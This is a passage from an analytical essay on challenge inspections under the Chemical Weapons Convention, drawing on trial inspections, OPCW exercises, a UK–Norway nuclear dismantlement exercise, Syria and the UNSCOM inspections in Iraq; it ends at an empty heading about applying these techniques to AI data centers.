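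Staff reactions to questions can also mislead inspectors. An officer who guards nuclear weapons may hesitate for fear of revealing a real secret, while a practiced liar may answer calmly. In the British trials, both obstruction and eagerness to help seemed suspicious. Inspectors therefore need evidence that depends less on the host's manner, such as a sample from a place they chose or records the site kept before the accusation.

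One advantage of the West German trial was that the inspectors paid attention to the staff's attitude to their own safety, which is more useful than whether they were friendly. People who handle nerve gas have reason to take precautions even when no inspectors are present. They could suspend those precautions for a visit only by moving the weapons or accepting a greater risk of an accident.

### Lessons that reached Part X

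The influence of the British trials is clearest in paragraph 48, which lists protective measures. In 1990 Cooper described removing sensitive papers from "office spaces," logging off computer systems and turning off "data-indicating devices," and the final treaty uses almost the same words. The phrase "data-indicating devices" is unusual enough that coincidence seems unlikely. British officials most likely supplied the wording, although Cooper may have taken it from a draft that was already circulating.

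The rule on random selective access also covers separate buildings first and then the inside of a sensitive building, the same order as Cooper's two examples.

The origin of other measures is less obvious. Neither Cooper's article nor the West German report mentions restricting sample analysis to scheduled chemicals. Both concern government sites, where the host is usually more worried about revealing the design of a weapon than a chemical recipe.

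The Federal Republic of Germany drew up its own list of proposals after the depot trial. The table compares the two countries' main lessons with the final text.

| Practice or proposal in the trials | Rule in Part X |
|---|---|
| British hosts let inspectors choose which bunkers and zones to enter | The host may use random selective access for buildings and their interiors |
| British hosts covered equipment, and both countries recommended securing papers and switching off computers | The host may take all these measures |
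| West Germany considered site plans necessary for an inspection | The host must give inspectors a scale map of the site |
| West Germany wanted a short briefing that did not use up inspection time | The briefing lasts up to three hours and comes before the 84-hour inspection |
| West Germany wanted staff to provide data on water and energy use | The two sides negotiate what information the host provides |
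| West Germany wanted precise rules on the observer's access and questions | The observer has some defined rights, but the host decides how much of the site he or she sees |
| West Germany wanted access to sensitive areas in cases of doubt or reasonable suspicion | The host can limit access but must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion by other means |

A treaty rule may match a proposal from a trial without having come from that trial. West Germany ran its trial under the draft treaty of February 1989, so some of the rules may already have been in that draft. Several delegations could also have proposed maps and briefings independently, because the need for them was obvious. The evidence for direct influence is strongest for random selective access, because Cooper explains which problem in the trials led to it.

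Negotiators accepted the practical proposals more fully than those that would have given inspectors extra rights, such as access to sensitive areas whenever they had reasonable grounds for suspicion. The experience at the depot supported this right of access only for sites where covers were enough to protect sensitive items, and governments with more sensitive sites might not have drawn the same conclusion.

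The trials also could not settle the political argument over who should make the final decision. In August 1990, after most of the trials had taken place, the Swedish diplomat leading the chemical weapons talks reported that consultations on challenge inspections were still inconclusive. The delegations had agreed to call them "inspections on request," which sounded less hostile, but the final treaty used the older name, "challenge inspections." They remained one of the most contentious issues until the last stage of the negotiations in 1992, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

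### No violation for the inspectors to find

The British and West German accounts do not mention any planted violation, such as an empty gas shell hidden in a bunker, a falsified purchase record or staff trained to maintain a false story. They therefore include no example of managed access detecting a violation or failing to detect one.

A test of inspectors has to answer two questions: how often they clear an innocent host, and how often they mistakenly clear a guilty one. Trials with innocent hosts can help with only the first. But the value of a clean report depends on both, as Bayes' rule shows:

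odds of guilt after a clean report = odds of guilt before × (chance of clearing a guilty host ÷ chance of clearing an innocent host)

Suppose the trials had established that inspectors clear 95% of innocent hosts. The trials could have gone equally well whether inspectors would clear 90% of guilty hosts or just 20%. If the chance that a host is guilty is 50% before an inspection, a clean report lowers it only to about 49% in the first case, but to about 17% in the second.

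Hiding something in all six British trials would have given more evidence of how often inspectors find hidden items, but six trials are too few to measure this well. Inspectors who found a hidden item only 60% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of finding it in all six. A perfect record would therefore have been good evidence that they usually succeeded, but it would not have ruled out a high failure rate. The sites also differed so much that success at a bunker would have been a poor guide to success in a laboratory.

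The inspectors would have to be unsure whether there was anything to find. If they knew that the organizers had hidden a shell, they could keep searching until they found it, and if they knew there was none, they might stop early. In a better design, the organizers would hide an item at some sites, chosen at random, without telling the inspectors which ones. The organizers would then count false accusations as well as missed violations, because inspectors who accused every host would miss no violations.

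The items used in a trial inspection would also need to suit the accusation. Inert shells could represent a stockpile, and a harmless chemical could stand in for an agent if the inspectors tested for it the same way. To represent secret production, the organizers might also have to alter purchase records and operating logs. Finding a pallet of dummy shells would show little about whether the same team could detect a small laboratory.

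Role-play could have given hosts some of a real violator's motivation. The British organizers who gave an observer a spying mission could also have told a host to keep a pallet hidden throughout the inspection, and rewarded the staff for succeeding. The staff would not have feared exposing a real crime, but they would have used delay, covers and selective openness to deceive the inspectors.

### Friends on both sides

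Cooper describes the British trials as "national" exercises. If the hosts and inspectors all worked for the same government, a host might have shown more than it would have shown foreigners, because a leak was less likely and would have done less harm. In that case, a government might give less access in a real challenge inspection than it gave in the trials, particularly to a team that included experts from an unfriendly state.

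Friendly inspectors may also learn less than hostile ones, because a hostile state could combine what its nationals remembered with satellite images, intercepted messages and other intelligence that a British inspector did not have. The nuclear scientist's failure to work out the building's purpose is encouraging, but it does not show that a foreign intelligence service would have failed too.

Britain and Germany, which published the results of their own trials, had both argued for challenge inspections in Geneva, so they had reason to report that the trials had gone well. Their unfavourable findings are therefore somewhat more credible, including the British inspectors' frustration and the German warning that a real team might need considerable time and staff to close and watch the gates of a large site.

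The components plant held a real secret and the inspectors were capable, so the trial there could test whether Britain, with no violation to hide, could protect its nuclear secrets. But because there was no violation to find, the trial could not measure how often inspectors would miss one, which a government would need to know before trusting a clean report on its enemy.

In August 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union reached preliminary agreement on two bilateral trial challenge inspections. Trials between adversaries could have been a more demanding test, because neither side could have relied on the other's goodwill and each would have had secrets to protect. Both countries also had chemical weapons (the Soviet Union had just put its stockpile at 40,000 tonnes), so they could have sent the same inspectors to depots with and without the weapons and compared the findings.

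## Exercises since 1997 and the absence of a real challenge inspection

By 2002, five years after the Convention took effect, at least eight countries had held trial challenge inspections: Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. OPCW representatives joined some of them. India had been wary of such inspections during the negotiations, so it may have held its trial mainly to prepare for being inspected. Tucker points out that all the trials used small teams of about ten people, while a large military base or chemical works might need far more.

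The trial in Brazil showed how much an inspection depends on language. Some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75% of what they heard. That was probably enough to follow a tour of the site, but it would have been harder to notice slight differences between a worker's account and a manager's, for example about a missing drum.

An interpreter supplied by the host could help, but could also soften an awkward answer. The OPCW employed few interpreters who knew the technical vocabulary, and it cannot add an outside linguist to a team without a lengthy approval process. Tucker's workshop suggested hiring translators to work remotely on documents and recordings. They could translate a log book but would be less useful in an interview, where inspectors have to understand each answer before asking the next question.

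At American military sites, the main problem was the hosts' uninformative opening briefings. The United States has continued to hold trials. Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* cites one that ended in 2001 and another at Joint Base Charleston, in South Carolina, that the American military reported in 2019. A 2010 Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction includes a standing process for planning such exercises.

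The OPCW also runs its own field exercises. The sixth took place in Thailand in 2011, after earlier ones in Brazil, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, according to the Thai news site RYT9. It involved 25 inspectors, many more than the early trials. The OPCW (2011) announced that the exercise began on 27 October with a mock request in The Hague. Field work started four days later at an undisclosed site. Greengarden quotes an OPCW video about the exercise in which an uncooperative host is "the most probable scenario". But Thailand had agreed to hold the exercise, so its officials could only pretend to be uncooperative.

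### Walker's lessons for hosts and inspectors

John Walker drew on the British trials in his advice to Tucker's workshop. He urged hosts to be open, accurate and flexible, and to meet the inspectors twice a day to discuss problems. That allows about seven meetings in an 84-hour inspection, so a dispute over a locked room need not wait long for a decision.

Walker reminded hosts that the inspectors represent the whole OPCW, not the government that made the accusation. A host that forgets this may treat every question as hostile and make neutral inspectors suspicious.

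He urged inspectors to concentrate on the areas relevant to the accusation and look for evidence to corroborate what the host told them. They should follow audit trails through the site's records. If something did not fit, they should ask the host to explain it and watch for evasion.

Walker also warned inspectors not to build the mission around their equipment. A team can analyze only a few samples on site, and waiting for the results would waste time that it could spend reading records and talking to staff. He said that every second counts, but he also recommended a steady pace. In the workshop's scenario, the host restricts access to a laboratory on the third day, when inspectors who exhausted themselves on the first may be too tired to argue well.

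### What changes with a team of 30

The workshop took place in Washington from 29 to 31 May 2002. Its 28 experts came from Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Africa, Switzerland, Britain and the United States, and more than half were American. They talked through a fictional inspection in which a team of 30 inspected a complex with about 50 structures. They did not carry it out, so their conclusions about logistics are informed estimates. But the scenario raised problems that a ten-person exercise would hardly reveal.

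One difficulty was getting the team there. The OPCW has no aircraft and had found buying or chartering them too expensive. In the scenario, the airlines can take only ten inspectors per flight, so the team is too large to travel together and arrives on four flights over two days, with all its equipment on one of them.

Staffing was a bigger problem. The workshop expected each inspector to spend eight hours a day inspecting, eight on reports and support, and eight resting. A team of 30 would therefore have ten people inspecting at any one time. The participants also wanted three or four groups of two or three inspectors to watch the gates and important buildings around the clock, which would take six to twelve people. Unless some inspectors kept watch during their support hours, few or none would be left to search the buildings.

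On the same schedule, a team of ten would have only three or four people inspecting at once. Two could watch one gate while the others went inside. This may work at a small site in a friendly exercise, but it would leave most of a large complex unwatched. The host in the scenario therefore helps the inspectors by sealing all the gates but one, although it also sends home the workers they might have interviewed.

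A larger team also has to share information. Inspectors reading invoices might find an unexpected ingredient that colleagues in a storeroom should look for. Ten people can share much of this over a meal, but workshop participants wanted a larger team to have a command center where the groups could compare notes, with radio code words to protect confidential information.

The participants also expected intense press interest. In the scenario, television crews wait at the main gate and hire boats to film from the river. The host holds daily briefings to declare its innocence, but the team leader needs approval from both the host and the Director-General to make even a limited statement. The workshop recommended that a senior OPCW press adviser join the team.

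Nine years later, the exercise in Thailand had a team of 25 inspectors, close to the number in the scenario. It could test how they worked together, but an announced exercise would not attract the attention a government would face after a real accusation.

### British inspectors at a mock nuclear weapons laboratory

Britain and Norway tested similar methods outside the Convention, in two exercises on verifying the dismantlement of a nuclear weapon. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe a visit in December 2008 for inspectors to get to know the mock facilities in Norway, and a longer one in June 2009, when they monitored the dismantlement. The two countries swapped roles, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed state called Torland and Britain playing the non-nuclear state of Luvania, which sent the inspectors.

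Torland had declared that it would dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs and invited Luvania to follow one through the process. A cobalt source stood in for the bomb's plutonium. The inspectors had to confirm that nobody removed or replaced the radioactive core as it moved between sealed containers and into a monitored store.

The hosts protected their secrets more strictly than a host probably would in a challenge inspection. They took away the inspectors' phones and watches, had them simulate a change of clothes, searched them with metal detectors and read their notes before they left the secure area. They covered sensitive objects and marked off forbidden zones. They also supplied all the instruments inside the secure area, and their own staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched.

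To check the core without revealing its design, the inspectors used an "information barrier." This device measured the radiation from a closed container, showed a green light if the reading matched the declared material and a red light if not, and then deleted the data. As with the most restrictive software for chemical samples, inspectors could not easily tell whether the device was working. The two countries reduced this problem by designing the device together from standard parts, so inspectors could swap parts before use and take them away for checking. But during the exercise, nobody checked whether the host's equipment was genuine.

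To detect tampering, the inspectors mixed glitter into the adhesive on each seal and photographed the random pattern. They could compare later photographs with the originals to see whether anyone had replaced a seal. This worked well, but some seals peeled off painted walls, and applying and checking so many took a lot of time.

The two governments did not solve a problem with covers. The inspectors could not seal some covers because the hosts needed the tools under them for the dismantlement. A host could have used such a cover to hide a second radioactive source or a container for removing the core. At times the inspectors also outnumbered the hosts, which gave some inspectors a chance to take measurements unsupervised.

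Both sides thought the first visit had settled most questions of access, but they still had to negotiate many details during the second. The hosts learned to consider requests together, because facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. They suggested that a host agree to requests only in principle until it has seen them all. But inspectors in a challenge inspection revise their plan as they learn more, so the host could never be sure it had seen every request.

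At the end, the inspectors reported high confidence that they had followed the declared object from start to finish, and the hosts were satisfied that they had protected their secrets. But none of the measurements could prove that the object had ever been an Odin bomb. A dishonest host could have dismantled a dummy containing the right material and kept the real weapon.

Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledge that both teams felt confident despite "obvious weaknesses" in the verification methods and the host's security. That confidence is therefore poor evidence that either the inspectors or the hosts could have withstood a determined opponent. The task was also easier than a challenge inspection in one important way, because the inspectors had to follow one object that the host had shown them, whereas chemical weapons inspectors may have to search an entire site for something the host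 says is not there.

### No requests, and a partly prepared inspectorate

The OPCW (2012) reported no requests for a challenge inspection in 2011, the year of the exercise in Thailand. Its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that, as of 7 July 2025, no member had requested a challenge inspection or a formal investigation of alleged use since the treaty took effect in 1997.

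In the same note, the Director-General told the Executive Council that the Secretariat had remained ready for both. The OPCW has a mobile laboratory, a network of outside laboratories and a center that keeps equipment ready for short-notice missions. During the year under review, 11 new inspectors completed mandatory training. Sixteen people attended a workshop on the practical side of challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use, and 18 inspectors took a course in diplomatic negotiation. In May 2025, 13 inspectors practiced complex scenarios with live chemical agents in Slovakia.

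Such training can prepare inspectors to take samples safely and negotiate access. But the note lists no full practice inspection that year in which a large team negotiated access to a host's site.

The number of inspectors has also fallen. Tucker's scenario was based on an inspectorate of 200, so a team of 30 would take 15% of the inspectors. Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, puts the number at about 100, so the same team would take about 30%. Inspectors' employment is also limited to seven years, so those who practiced in Thailand would normally have left by the end of 2018. In November 2024, the member states allowed the Director-General to rehire former inspectors, and he reports that this has noticeably helped.

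Other gaps are for the member states to close. The table shows how many of the 193 had, by 31 May 2025, made the standing arrangements an inspection team would need.

| Arrangement | In place | Partly in place | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year visas for inspectors, or no visa requirement | 144 | 29 | 20 |
| Designated points of entry | 142 | 0 | 51 |
| Clearance for special flights | 51 | 43 | 99 |
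| Radio frequencies for the team | 86 | 0 | 107 |

The visa figures include states that had only promised to issue the visas, and those left out had either not replied or given incomplete information. A host could exploit these gaps because its 108 hours start only when the team lands. If a visa takes an extra three days, the host gains three more days to prepare.

### Why governments have not asked

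A government that requests a challenge inspection accuses another, in front of every other member, of breaking the Convention. Participants in Tucker's workshop thought that one or two inspections a year would make requests seem normal. But each year without a request has made the first one a bigger event. Bertha expects it to attract enormous political and media attention, along with unrealistic hopes of a clear result.

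Some workshop participants wondered whether a government should request an inspection just to test the procedure, but the group concluded that a request without a real foundation could do as much harm as no requests at all. A trivial violation would not justify a request either, which leaves only serious accusations, where an inconclusive result would be most embarrassing.

A government with a serious accusation may still hesitate over when to make it. Many countries would regard a request without private talks beforehand as a "slap in the face," according to Tucker, but the talks could give a violator time to remove evidence. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a government must exhaust these consultations before requesting an inspection. The European Union disagrees. Greengarden cites the strongest evidence for the EU's view, which is that negotiators changed a draft saying states "shall"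 make every effort to consult to say that they "should, whenever possible." The EU has the better legal argument, but a government that relied on it would still face the complaint that it had skipped diplomacy.

Protecting intelligence is another concern. In 2000, the United States accused Iran of holding several thousand tons of chemical agents but never requested an inspection. Tucker suggested that the United States may have been reluctant to disclose sensitive intelligence. The treaty does not require a government to name its sources, but workshop participants warned that information given to the Executive Council would probably leak. Yet inspectors would not know where to look without precise information.

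The accused government can also retaliate with its own request. Greengarden suggests that several countries could reduce this risk by making a joint request, and predicts that the Council would block a retaliatory request as frivolous. That prediction is doubtful, because blocking a vindictive request takes the same 31 votes as blocking a genuine one.

Some critics blame the OPCW for the lack of challenge inspections. A review published by NDU Press (2018) faults Busch and Pilat for urging inspectors to go further without addressing the limits that member states impose. For challenge inspections, the limit is also legal, since the OPCW cannot start one unless a member requests it.

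### Syria

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, during its civil war, but chemical attacks continued. On 7 April 2018, a gas cylinder dropped from a helicopter killed about 43 people in the rebel-held town of Douma. A week later, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons, including the Barzah research center near Damascus. Greengarden argues that the three countries should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

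OPCW inspectors had already been to Barzah under a November 2016 Executive Council decision, which ordered inspections there twice a year with unfettered access to every building and room. The OPCW told Syria on 19 January 2017 that a team would come ten days later, but Syria postponed the visit, citing security, and admitted the inspectors only on 25 February. They did not see every area. A second inspection that November found no scheduled chemicals in the samples and no suspicious activity.

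If both sides had kept to the deadlines, a challenge inspection would have given Syria about five days to prepare instead of more than five weeks. But Syria could have used managed access to restrict what the inspectors saw, whereas the Council's decision entitled them, at least on paper, to enter every room.

Attackers in Syria mostly used chlorine, which would also have complicated a challenge inspection because it is not on the treaty's schedules and has many lawful uses, including in making medicines. If Syria had restricted the sample analysis to scheduled chemicals, the results would not have shown whether chlorine was present. Even a large stock of chlorine cylinders would have proved little unless inspectors could link them to the attacks through delivery records or modified bombs.

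An inspection that found nothing could have helped Syria claim innocence. Laura Holgate, a former American official, similarly warned that if OPCW teams sent into Syria found nothing, the result would help Syria's ally Russia discredit the organization. Greengarden replies that the accusers could request another inspection, since the treaty sets no limit. After one failure, though, they would probably find it harder to persuade other governments that a second request was justified.

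He is more persuasive about intelligence. Governments could support their accusation with thousands of public videos of the attacks. The videos would not have shown where Syria kept its chemicals, but naming Barzah would have revealed little, since inspectors already knew about it. Secrecy would have mattered more for the other stocks, some of which American officials believed were scattered among schools and apartment buildings. A request to inspect one of those addresses could have exposed a source and would have covered only one of many hiding places.

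Governments also had other ways to investigate. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission for Syria, created in 2014, sent a team five days after the Douma attack. Explosives and a hostile crowd helped keep the team out of the town until almost a week after it reached Syria. A challenge inspection team would have faced similar dangers, and the one in Tucker's scenario brings six tons of equipment. The mission found that the attackers had used a chemical containing reactive chlorine, but it had no mandate to identify them. A separate investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations had been able to assign blame until Russia vetoed its renewal.

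The OPCW has since described such ad hoc missions as the way its members have chosen to deal with suspected violations. Besides Syria, it has carried out missions connected with toxic chemicals in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain. These missions let governments investigate an attack without the political risk of the first challenge inspection. Negotiators designed challenge inspections to find a hidden factory before anyone uses what it makes, and ad hoc missions are less suited to that task.

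## Judging whether the access was enough

An inspection team reports the facts it found, and under paragraph 59 of Part X it must also assess how much access and cooperation it received and how far these enabled it to fulfill its mandate. The Executive Council, not the team, then decides whether the state has broken the Convention. The Council needs both parts of the report because finding nothing is good evidence of innocence if the team searched every building, but very little if the main suspect building stayed locked.

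### From the site to the Council

The team seals its raw data when the inspection ends, although the host can ask for copies of the inspectors' notebooks. The Convention sets deadlines for three reports. The last column gives the resulting dates for the scenario from Tucker's workshop, in which the inspection ends on July 10.

| Report | Deadline | Who receives it | Latest date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
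| Preliminary | 72 hours after the team returns to its normal place of work | The Director-General, who passes it to both states and the Council | Three days after the team is back in The Hague |
| Draft final | 20 days after the inspection ends | The host | July 30 |
| Final | 30 days after the inspection ends | Both states, the Council and all other members | August 9 |

Outside laboratories may still be analyzing samples when the preliminary report is due, so the first account governments see could lack the most important result. Tucker explains that the 20-day deadline leaves time for the analysis.

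When the report is in draft, the host can identify confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons that it wants to keep inside the Technical Secretariat. The Secretariat adopts the host's proposed changes "wherever possible" but at its own discretion. For example, it could refuse to remove a plant's production yield from a report about missing ingredients because the figure is relevant to the accusation.

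The Secretariat keeps detailed information about the suspicion in an appendix under safeguards. The workshop expected the final report to run to a few hundred pages and to include the observer's comments and recommendations, but not any intelligence the observer had given the team. Most governments would therefore judge the case without the most detailed evidence and would have to rely heavily on the team's assessment of its own access.

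Under Article IX, the Council reviews whether any non-compliance has occurred, whether the request was within the scope of the treaty, and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. The requesting and inspected states may take part in this review, but not in the earlier vote on whether to stop the inspection. If the Council concludes that further action is necessary, it takes measures to restore compliance and can make recommendations to the Conference of all member states.

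A finding of abuse needs a two-thirds majority, which is 28 of the 41 members. In the workshop's scenario, the host's deputy foreign minister asks for such a finding because the inspectors found no credible evidence against his country. He wants the United States to pay his government's expenses and lost profits, plus punitive damages. His argument is weak because a request can be reasonable even if the inspection does not confirm the suspicion. Even for an abusive request, the treaty mentions only the inspection's "financial implications," not punitive damages.

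The Council's first question covers *any* non-compliance, and the treaty requires the host to make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion. The Council could therefore find that a host broke the treaty by offering nothing in place of access to a closed room, even if nobody found a weapon. This could matter because the workshop thought a violator would almost certainly keep inspectors out of a room full of chemical munitions, since refusing would do it less political damage than being caught. At best, participants expected inspectors to find a "whiff of cordite," such as a pattern of discrepancies.

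### When innocent and guilty hosts refuse the same room

A host's refusal to grant access is weak evidence of guilt, because an innocent host may also refuse in order to protect a secret. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20% chance that a site is illicit, and the host refuses to let them into a laboratory. If 80% of guilty hosts and 60% of innocent hosts with such a laboratory would refuse, the refusal should raise the inspectors' estimate only to 25%.

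The inspectors then ask for a sample from the laboratory's drain, to be tested only for scheduled chemicals. If 10% of innocent hosts and 40% of guilty ones would refuse this too, a second refusal should raise the estimated probability of guilt from 25% to about 57%. The percentages are invented, but an innocent host usually has much less reason to refuse the second request, since the test would reveal little about an unrelated secret. Inspectors therefore learn most from requests that an innocent host could easily grant and a guilty one could not.

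Inspectors can also check whether the host's limits fit the secret it claims to be protecting. The host may point out sensitive areas and equipment at the opening briefing, before it knows exactly what the inspectors will ask for. If it says then that a laboratory contains a secret electronic sensor, covering the sensor makes sense, but refusing to open the solvent cupboard needs another explanation. Inspectors should be more suspicious if the host changes its explanation each time they suggest a way to inspect that would still protect the secret. This check is less useful if the host exercises its right not to give its reasons. In that case, the team can report that it could not judge whether the limits were necessary.

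Records, interviews and samples are more convincing if they agree, but a host that controls all three can make them agree. Agreement counts for more if the inspectors chose whom to interview and where to sample, or if a supplier outside the site holds a copy of an invoice. Inspectors should expect some gaps. Hatt (2001), in *Misunderestimated Arms Control*, warns that even a cooperative government can't always produce key staff at short notice, perfect records or complete recollections. A missing page matters more if it covers the weeks named in the accusation, and more still if the host also refuses to let inspectors talk to the people who worked then.

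### Two hosts at the same complex

By the end of the workshop's scenario, the inspectors have had some access to every structure at the chemical complex and have found no Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals in their few samples, but some ambiguities remain. The scenario never reveals whether the host was making chemical weapons.

The host has given the inspectors good reasons for doubt. Confidential government work might explain why it closed most of the laboratory, but not why it offered no other evidence about the high-security area. Nor does it explain why the host refused samples from the waste drums, since the inspectors could have limited their tests to scheduled chemicals. Because the workers had been sent home, the inspectors also could not compare the manager's account with anyone else's.

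A fair report would list these facts and conclude that the access was not enough to settle whether anyone had made or stored chemical agents in the laboratory. It should not claim that the host is guilty, because officials may have been clumsily protecting an ordinary secret, or hiding something illegal but unrelated to chemical weapons, such as drums of waste they planned to dump in the river.

In a second hypothetical case, another host has the same complex and faces the same accusation. This host also refuses to let the inspectors walk through its high-security area, which contains a new radar-absorbing paint for the air force. But it covers the painted panels, opens the door and turns on the lights. It allows wipe samples from two fume hoods and a liquid sample from a waste drum, all tested only for scheduled chemicals. The workers stay on the site, and the inspectors choose whom to interview.

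The American accusation rests partly on a telephone call about missing ingredients and on unusual activity at night. The host's records show that a delivery arrived three weeks late, and the supplier confirms the date. Overtime sheets show that a night shift was catching up on the delayed order. Two workers, interviewed separately and without knowing the questions in advance, describe the same delay.

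If the samples are clean, the team could report that its access was enough to answer the allegation of large-scale production, even though it did not see everything. It would have to be more cautious about the allegation that the host had made more than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals, because they could have been made in a fume hood that nobody tested. The team should therefore assess its access separately for each allegation, since the same closed area may matter much more for one than for another.

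### Special arrangements in Iraq

The United Nations inspections in Iraq in the 1990s show how limits on access worked when the host was hostile and had concealed weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. It created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to carry out inspections, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with Iraq's nuclear program.

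These inspectors had much stronger legal powers than a challenge inspection team would. The Security Council had demanded immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access, and Iraq remained under economic sanctions. Hatt, a British commissioner of UNSCOM, calls its powers "largely unprecedented" and stresses that the Council imposed them on a defeated state. A state hosting a challenge inspection has joined the Convention voluntarily and has a legal right to protect its secrets.

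UNSCOM nevertheless ended up negotiating over access. It had begun to inspect the security services and ministries it suspected of hiding weapons, and Iraq turned its teams away. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records one refusal on 13 June 1996, despite a new resolution demanding entry. Later that month, UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, went to Baghdad and established special procedures for "sensitive sites."

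According to a declassified US Department of Defense note, *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities*, Ekéus believed he had no other way to make Iraq comply. He argued that the procedures secured Iraq's commitment to allow inspections at any site. He later told the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the Iraq war, that they involved some delay but guaranteed inspections would take place.

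The delay could undermine an inspection. Ekéus told reporters in June 1996 that Iraq had moved weapons around the country on trucks while inspectors were there and returned them to their original sites afterwards (United Nations, 1996). According to the American note, Iraq later used the new procedures to delay inspectors and limit their access.

In December 1997 Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekéus, told the Iraqi government that the procedures "had not worked." UNSCOM's *Letter Dated 17 December 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997) describes the changes the two sides agreed. Iraq would allow more than the previous limit of four inspectors into a sensitive site, depending on its size and complexity. The chief inspector could also enter immediately to make sure that nobody was moving or burning documents.

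But Iraq excluded the most secret rooms at these sites, and it refused all access to "presidential and sovereign sites." It would not provide a list or map of them, saying this would help the United States bomb them. The fear may have been sincere, but without a list or map UNSCOM could not know how much of the country was closed to it.

Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, negotiated access to eight Iraqi presidential sites in February 1998, when an American-led attack seemed only days away (Diamond and Leklem, *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites*). Annan's *Letter Dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998) set out the detailed rules. Senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors as observers. The inspectors had to consider any Iraqi comments about entering a particular building, but then decided for themselves what to do. A challenge inspection team under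 the Convention has no such power, because it must negotiate the extent of its access to each place.

The visits took place between 26 March and 2 April, with about 71 inspectors and 20 diplomats. Annan (1998) forwarded their reports in *Letter Dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General*. Iraqi officials objected on security grounds to aerial photographs, satellite navigation equipment and sketches of buildings, but the two sides compromised each time. The inspectors took soil samples and spot-checked computers. When keys were missing, officials were often ready to break down doors, including steel ones.

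The inspectors could survey the sites for future reference, but the visits revealed little about what the buildings had contained before the agreement. Charles Duelfer, who led the inspectors, emphasized that this was "not a search-type mission" and that Iraq had had over a month to prepare. Iraq would still have scored well for cooperation.

### How the arrangements broke down

In May 1998 Butler told the Security Council that Iraq had sufficiently met its requirements on access to sites and equipment. On 5 August Iraq halted UNSCOM's disarmament work, and on 31 October it ended all of UNSCOM's activities. The inspectors withdrew, then returned on 17 November after Iraq promised full cooperation.

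Annan (1998), in *Letter Dated 15 December 1998 from the Secretary-General*, passed on two assessments of the following month. Butler reported that Iraq had broken its promise. His inspectors had what he called solid evidence of banned material at a site that Iraq said was a headquarters of the ruling Ba'ath Party. Iraq insisted on special procedures and wanted a formal letter stating what the inspectors were looking for, which would also have told it what to remove. The inspectors never obtained satisfactory access. Iraq let them into a former headquarters of its Special Security Organization, but it had emptied the building and would not say where the contents were.

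Other evidence was no better. UNSCOM requested 12 sets of documents on chemical weapons and missiles, and Iraq answered only one request, with 64 pages that did not seem to contain what the inspectors wanted. Iraqi officials interrupted interviews and prompted staff. During another inspection, they cited national security to impose conditions on photographing bombs, and the inspectors left without any photographs.

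Limited access worked better at a site that appeared to be a private home. Two female inspectors walked through briefly, with the residents' permission, and confirmed that it was a home. The restriction protected the family's privacy.

The IAEA reported on the same month and was satisfied with Iraq's cooperation. This does not necessarily contradict Butler, because the two organizations asked for different things. Much of the IAEA's work was returning to known sites, monitoring radiation and maintaining cameras, whereas UNSCOM was looking for hidden weapons and the records of what had happened to them. A team's assessment of cooperation is hard to interpret without knowing how demanding its requests were.

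The United States and Britain began bombing Iraq the next day, and UNSCOM never resumed its inspections. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group, by then under Duelfer, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons stockpile in 1991. It found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed production.

Butler had reported that UNSCOM could not give the Security Council the assurances it needed about Iraq's weapons. The access he had received supported that conclusion. But although Iraq had lied to inspectors and hidden evidence for years, its obstruction in 1998 did not prove that it had a large chemical stockpile or show what weapons it had left.

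Hatt argues that governments should not demand absolute proof of cheating before they act, because no feasible inspection is likely to provide it. That is reasonable, but a government that acts without such proof still needs evidence of a weapons program as well as of obstruction. He also warns inspectors not to exaggerate their findings to influence political leaders. Some governments gave Iraq the benefit of the doubt even when UNSCOM had evidence that Iraq's claims to have destroyed weapons were incomplete or misleading. The OPCW's Executive Council could split in the same way over a report that listed unanswered questions, especially if the accused state had allies on the Council.

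### Whether managed access favors the host

The summary of Tucker's workshop says that people wrongly portray managed access as a panacea, and that it "offers few if any benefits to the inspection team" because only the host asks for it. Inspectors can suggest ways to apply it during a dispute over a room, but they would always learn more from unrestricted access.

The main reply is that states would not have opened every site to inspection without some such protection. The American retreat from "anytime, anywhere" inspections supports this. No one can prove that the treaty would have failed without managed access, but if the United States and other heavily armed states had refused to join, inspectors would have had no access to the sites that mattered most.

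Iraq's case also supports the reply. UNSCOM had a legal right to unrestricted access, backed by sanctions and the threat of force, but Ekéus still had to bargain to get his teams into sensitive sites. Removing managed access from the Convention would not have enabled inspectors to enter a site if a government was determined to keep them out.

The workshop's complaint also leaves out how the host's duty to provide other evidence helps inspectors. If a host could close a room just by declaring it secret, inspectors would have nothing more to ask for. Under the Convention, they can propose a sample or an interview instead, and if the host refuses that too, they can report the refusal.

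The criticism is more persuasive about rules that help the host but protect few secrets, such as those that let it use up the 108 hours before entry and the 84 hours of inspection with needless delays. Negotiators could have required the host to open each building as soon as it was ready, and stopped the clock during delays the host caused, without exposing any secrets.

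## Applying the techniques to AI data centers

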